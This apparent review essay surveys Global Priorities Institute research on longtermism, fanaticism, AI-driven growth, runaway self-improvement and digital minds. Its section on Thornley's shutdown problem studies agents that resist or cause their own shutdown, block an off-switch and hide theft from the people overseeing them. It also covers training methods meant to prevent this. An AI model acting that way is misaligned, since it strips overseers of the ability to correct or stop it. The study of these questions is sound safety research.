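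The arithmetic in these corrections is right, but they matter less if you are unsure about the assumptions. Even a 1% chance of the original 10¹⁴ lives raises the AI figure back to one life per $100. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the EA Forum, makes the same point about risk, arguing that you can avoid the longtermist conclusion only if you think there is almost no chance that risk ever falls close to zero. Suppose you are 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% per century forever, but think there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 2.1 centuries, 21 times as much as if you were certain that risk would stay at 20%.

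Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions the usual estimate of annual extinction risk, 0.1%, which comes from the economist Nicholas Stern. Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, thinks it is at least ten times too high. If you find 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable, humanity's expected lifespan is 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same lifespan, and that is far closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. A few optimistic possibilities can therefore dominate the average, which strengthens the case for longtermism but also makes it depend on them.

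In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how many decisions longtermism applies to. He gives three reasons to expect few, according to Riley Harris's GPI summary: the effects of most actions fade quickly, we often can't predict the ones that last, and we may not know about the options with the best long-run effects. This is a stronger objection to the view that the far future should settle nearly every choice than to Greaves and MacAskill's claim, which covers only the most important decisions. For a donor who can give to any cause, their claim holds if there is just one outstanding long-term option.

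### If later events cancel the benefit

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) uses a model that includes uncertainty about the far future to compare two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that adds 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research on preventing pandemics, which slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Later events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, might wipe out the second benefit. For example, if the research prevents a pandemic but another disaster kills everyone in the year 5000, the research makes no difference after that.

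In the model, humanity spreads out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, while the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit shrinks at a constant rate. According to Thorstad's account, the research is better than the health programme if that rate is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century.

Thorstad thinks settlers would fill up each planet before moving on. If each step of five light years takes a thousand years, expansion is 20 times slower and reaches 1/8,000 as many stars by any given date. The break-even rate falls only about tenfold, to 0.0000145 a year (about 0.15% per century), because the research's value is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the rate. Halving the rate therefore makes the research 16 times as valuable.

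The break-even rate also depends on how much the money can achieve. Tarsney's rate holds only if $1 million raises the chance of survival by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI is equivalent to 10⁻⁸ for the same amount, an effect half a million times as large. Even an effect 10,000 times as large as Tarsney's would raise the break-even rate about tenfold.

Because of the fourth power, even unlikely scenarios can matter a lot. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the true rate is ten times below break-even gives the research ten times the expected value of the health programme. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

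### Cluelessness

All of these models assume that we can at least assign probabilities to the long-run effects of our actions. Cluelessness is the worry that we have no adequate basis for judging whether those effects are good or bad on balance. Andreas Mogensen developed it in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He considers people whose evidence is too thin to support one exact probability, and who must therefore use a set of reasonable ones. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability assignment in the set.

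A donor can give $100 to bednets or to a local theatre. Giving to bednets has the higher expected value on some reasonable probability assignments, but the lower on others, where saving lives changes the size of the population in a way that turns out badly in the long run. The rule then allows either gift, however good the trial evidence for bednets is. Mogensen concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that takes the long run seriously, accounts for how uncertain we are and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists.

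Greaves and MacAskill answer this kind of argument without naming him. They think the unpredictable effects of trivial choices cancel out, since a shopping trip is as likely to lead to the birth of a future tyrant as to prevent it. Work on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they find it too pessimistic to say that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also deny that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which $100 of AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives, though they are less confident of this than of their claim about a single best estimate.

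Greaves and MacAskill also face a harder objection, which they illustrate with medieval people who wanted to help the far future. Those people might have tried to spread Christianity by force, with no idea that science was what mattered. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" as one more possibility and still act on our best estimates. That makes the decision rational, but it doesn't make the estimates any more reliable.

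Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the imprecision argument is mostly about the size of the benefit, but Mogensen's argument needs only one reasonable assignment of probabilities on which the work is expected to do harm. For example, safety research might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, and it isn't obviously unreasonable to take that possibility seriously. But Mogensen's argument doesn't support favouring the near term, because bednets also have long-run effects, which Greaves and MacAskill set aside. If those effects are impossible to judge, so is the overall value of bednets.

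### Fanaticism

Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but if you choose it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people you could have saved will die. Many people think this shows that something is wrong with relying on expected value when probabilities are tiny.

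Greaves and MacAskill rely here on a paper by Nick Beckstead and the GPI philosopher Teruji Thomas, who show how hard it is to refuse such gambles consistently. In the paper's example, someone swaps a good outcome that is certain for a 99% chance of a prize ten times as good. Each further swap reduces the chance of winning by 1% of its current value and makes the prize ten times better again. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning is about two in a billion. If every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain outcome.

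To stop this, you have to either refuse one of the swaps, however large the extra prize, or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that refuse a swap in this way timid. Such theories can be absurdly cautious, and may make the right choice depend on events that the choice can't affect. Giving up transitivity allows someone to prefer each option to the last and still end up worse off.

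Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences. One way to avoid being fanatical is to give less and less weight to extra value once the total is very large. But the total includes everyone who has ever lived, so whether you should take a gamble today may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. You might even have to refuse the gamble until you had asked an Egyptologist, despite knowing that you would take it whatever the answer. Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is easier to accept than this. His argument shows that the alternatives have serious problems, but someone who finds fanaticism absurd can accept that and conclude instead that every available theory has something badly wrong with it.

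Greaves and MacAskill also say that the probabilities in their own case aren't that small. They estimate that society could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, and people wear cycle helmets against risks of one in a million. The argument works less well for individuals, because a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by one in ten billion, and they admit that few everyday decisions depend on a probability like that.

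### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman, a researcher outside GPI, and GPI philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending more on preventing catastrophes, because standard cost-benefit analysis is enough. They estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

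If such a catastrophe killed half of all Americans, the spending would cost about $2.4 million per American life saved, without counting people abroad or future generations. American agencies routinely value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The estimate of 0.1 points is a judgement with no track record, much like Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI, but it could be four times too high and the spending would still pass a cost-benefit test.

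Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists should prefer the cost-benefit argument in politics. Governments that took the longtermist argument at face value would have to reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

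Thorstad's result doesn't threaten Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on safety, because it counts only the lives of people already alive. High risk even strengthens their argument, since it leaves more danger to remove. But if they are right, there is less reason for the optimism in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where safety improves because a planner spends the right amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley on this point.

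## Work on AI: growth, self-improvement and shutdown

If economic growth affects humanity's chances of survival, as *Existential Risk and Growth* suggests, it matters how much faster AI could make economies grow. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), by Philip Trammell at GPI and the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, surveys what economic models imply if machines can do most or all human work. A shorter version appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

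### Output, growth and wages

Most production today needs both people and machines. A second lorry is little use without a second driver, so an economy that keeps adding machines soon runs short of workers. Rich economies have grown at about 2% a year mainly because technology keeps making workers more productive. How much AI changes this depends on which jobs still need people.

If robots can do every job except building robots, output rises to a higher level but then grows no faster than before, because the supply of human builders limits the supply of robots. If robots can also build robots, the growth rate goes up. For example, if each robot produces enough in a year to pay for 0.4 new ones, and society invests a quarter of that output in new robots, the economy grows by about 10% a year (ignoring robots that wear out). If the robots also keep getting better, that rate rises every year.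 In the most extreme models, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Trammell and Korinek say physics rules this out, but an economy could follow such a path for a while, until it ran short of something like land or energy.

Automating research but not production has less certain effects. In Trammell and Korinek's September 2025 revision, technology grows at a rate proportional to L^λ/A^β, where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, the economy can buy researchers with its output, which grows with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as technology improves only if λ is larger than β. The usual estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is about 1/3, in which case automating research alone would raise long-run growth from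 a third of the population growth rate to half of it, probably with a period of faster growth first.

Natural resources earn under 5% of income, so they would slow growth less than one might expect. If their share stayed at 5% and machines did all the labor, each 1% of technological progress would support 20% growth in output, compared with about 1.5% when capital earns a third of income.

The share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero in nearly all the models with automated production. Wages might still rise. If workers' share fell from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, the average wage would double. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as the locals, wages end up where they started, and if their skills differ even slightly, the locals gain on average. But wages can fall if investors move money out of the equipment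 that makes workers productive and into robots, or if robots are perfect substitutes for people and both compete for a fixed supply of land. Trammell and Korinek don't think economists can predict which of these will happen.

### How much risk is growth worth?

These models leave out the possibility that AI kills everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the GPI affiliate Chad Jones, weighs that risk against growth. In its simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. A year of life for an average American is worth about six times what that person consumes in a year, so a 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, though, their lives become more valuable compared with extra consumption, and society should stop once a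 year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At 2% risk a year, it shouldn't start at all, because the risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

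A second model, which needs no estimate of the risk, calculates the largest one-off chance of extinction that society should accept in exchange for AI, if growth would otherwise be 2% a year and people would live to 100 on average. "Singularity" here means that consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Singularity | Singularity, lifespans doubled |
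|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk because welfare has a ceiling. When γ is 2, current American welfare is 6 on Jones's scale and the maximum is 7. The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer life, so doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk far more than any amount of money does.

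Jones also tries giving the future more weight. For a singularity with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91%, because the benefit now goes to a huge number of future people. For a longtermist, this supports rushing ahead only if the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If a society could get the same medical advances a few decades later at a lower risk, it would lose only a few decades of the benefit by waiting. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and spending on safety, and for a longtermist those are the options that matter most.

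### Doubts about runaway AI

According to the singularity hypothesis, AI will take over its own development, with each system designing a better one, until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than humans. In a model by Bostrom, the machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis's growth assumptions implausible in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and "undersupported" in the version he prepared for *Philosophical Studies*. He is willing to grant that AI may come close to human intelligence, and doubts only that it would then rapidly grow far beyond it.

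Thorstad starts with the burden of proof, noting that fast growth often slows and recalling a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks can also hold up a whole process. For example, speeding up only nine-tenths of an algorithm can never make it run more than ten times faster. Hardware faces physical limits too, as the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide. Finally, he points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

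Thorstad also finds the philosophers' positive arguments poorly supported. David Chalmers claims that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent machines, and his evidence is the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries.

But Thorstad's claim about ideas supports his argument less than he needs, because falling research productivity prevents runaway growth only if it falls fast enough. He cites computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity doubled every two years over that period, so about 18 times as much research effort produced a roughly three-million-fold improvement. Trammell and Korinek estimate that λ/β for the same industry is about 5, far above the 1 needed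 for runaway growth. If better chips meant more artificial researchers, the extra researchers would more than make up for the harder problems. The estimate may be too high, because chipmakers also benefited from discoveries in other industries.

There was little direct evidence on this when Thorstad wrote, but there is more now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that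 would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The finding is evidence against the claim that bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are already holding AI research back. It is weaker evidence about what happens later. For example, if AI made half of the research work instant but couldn't help with the other half, research would become twice as fast but could not speed up further.

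Thorstad also supports his point about linear gains with scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as it gets more data and computing power. He argues that the errors shrink too slowly to support even the proportional growth that Chalmers needs. But methods also improve, and according to a review that Trammell and Korinek cite, the computing power needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year.

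Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. Trammell and Korinek cite the length of the tasks AI systems can handle, which METR found was doubling about every seven months. This measure gets harder to use as the models improve, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

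Bottlenecks could still appear later. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI research may need information that only real-world economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job. If so, even a huge number of artificial researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

The evidence from 2026 does not establish runaway self-improvement. That would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, repeatedly, without the company adding ever more people and money. A lab's research speed might double early in a runaway, but it might also double once and stay there because the lab has a very good tool.

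### Agents that can be switched off

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, in the Global Priorities Institute's *Working Papers Series*, examines how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In Thornley's set-up, the agent can press the shutdown button, block it or leave it alone, in which case there is some chance that a person presses it. An agent that expects to achieve more by staying on has a reason to block the button, and one that expects to achieve more by shutting down has a reason to press it. Making the agent value both outcomes equally would remove these reasons, but a small change in the value of either outcome would bring one back. If shutting down and staying on are each worth 10 to the agent, a new opportunity worth 1 is enough to make it want to block the button.

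Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. He also finds that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will give up now to control whether it stays on. An impatient agent is therefore safer but less useful for long projects. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that some philosophers reject several of the conditions, including the assumption that agents plan by working backwards from their final choice. So the theorems don't cover every possible agent, and Thornley's own solution depends on that.

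Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action with the same time until shutdown. If shutdown comes after an hour either way, such an agent prefers earning £5 to earning £4, but it has no preference between any option that lasts one hour and any that lasts two. Having no preference is different from valuing the options equally. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician usually stays torn if the medical salary goes up by £100, whereas someone who valued the two careers exactly equally would now choose medicine. Similarly, a small bonus for staying on doesn't make Thornley's agent prefer to stay on.

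Suppose disabling the button costs the agent £1. Whether it then runs for one hour or two, it ends up £1 poorer than it could have been. All it gains is a better chance of the longer run, which it doesn't care about, so it leaves the button alone.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested the training method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents collected coins on small grids and had a limited number of moves, which they could extend by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown. Ordinary training rewards an agent for the coins it collects. The new method rewarded an agent for the share it collected of the coins available in a run of the length it chose, and cut the reward if it kept choosing the same length. The agents couldn't remember earlier runs, so their best strategy was to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible before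 the run ended.

The agents learned to do this. Conventionally trained agents chose the same length almost every time, while those trained with the new reward chose short and long runs about equally often and still collected nearly all the coins they could. This is a good check that the reward works as designed, but the agents were very simple, and the experiment rewarded them directly for choosing at random. It is harder to establish whether a capable agent trained this way would also refuse to give something up for control over its shutdown in a situation it had never seen. In April 2026 Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, followed up with work on generalisation in other trained agents and in language models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent's behaviour into a shutdown test, which could help to check this in more realistic settings.

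Even if the training works, the agent may cause other kinds of trouble. An agent that wants money and doesn't mind being switched off might still steal. It would then have a reason to hide what it's doing, because people who try to stop it would leave it with less money however long it runs. It might also learn to avoid obstacles in general, including the off switch. Thornley's proposal deals with one motive for resisting humans, and designers would still have to give the agent acceptable goals.

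Thornley's safeguard also faces an objection from decision theory. According to a familiar argument, agents that don't maximise expected utility can be exploited, so a sufficiently advanced AI will end up maximising it. To do that, an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. If the argument is right, a sufficiently advanced AI would fill in the gaps in its preferences, and the safeguard would disappear.

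Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, contends that this argument fails. In the standard example, an agent with incomplete preferences has no preference between £10 and a concert ticket, so it might swap the £10 for the ticket. It also has no preference between the ticket and £9, so it might then swap the ticket for £9, leaving it £1 worse off. The agent can avoid this loss, without having to rank money against concerts, by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. An AI could therefore be hard to exploit without maximising expected utility. This helps Thornley's case, although training might still push agents towards complete preferences for some other reason.

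### Digital minds

GPI's researchers also asked whether AI systems might have experiences, which would make their welfare matter too. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Andreas Mogensen challenged what may be the strongest argument that a mind can be made of any material, as long as its parts interact in the right way. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will be created by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Many also expected that within a decade of the first digital mind, such systems could have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans, but the experts disagreed about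 whether that welfare would be good or bad on balance. People who study digital minds are probably more likely than other researchers to think they are possible, so the 90% figure may be too high for experts in general.
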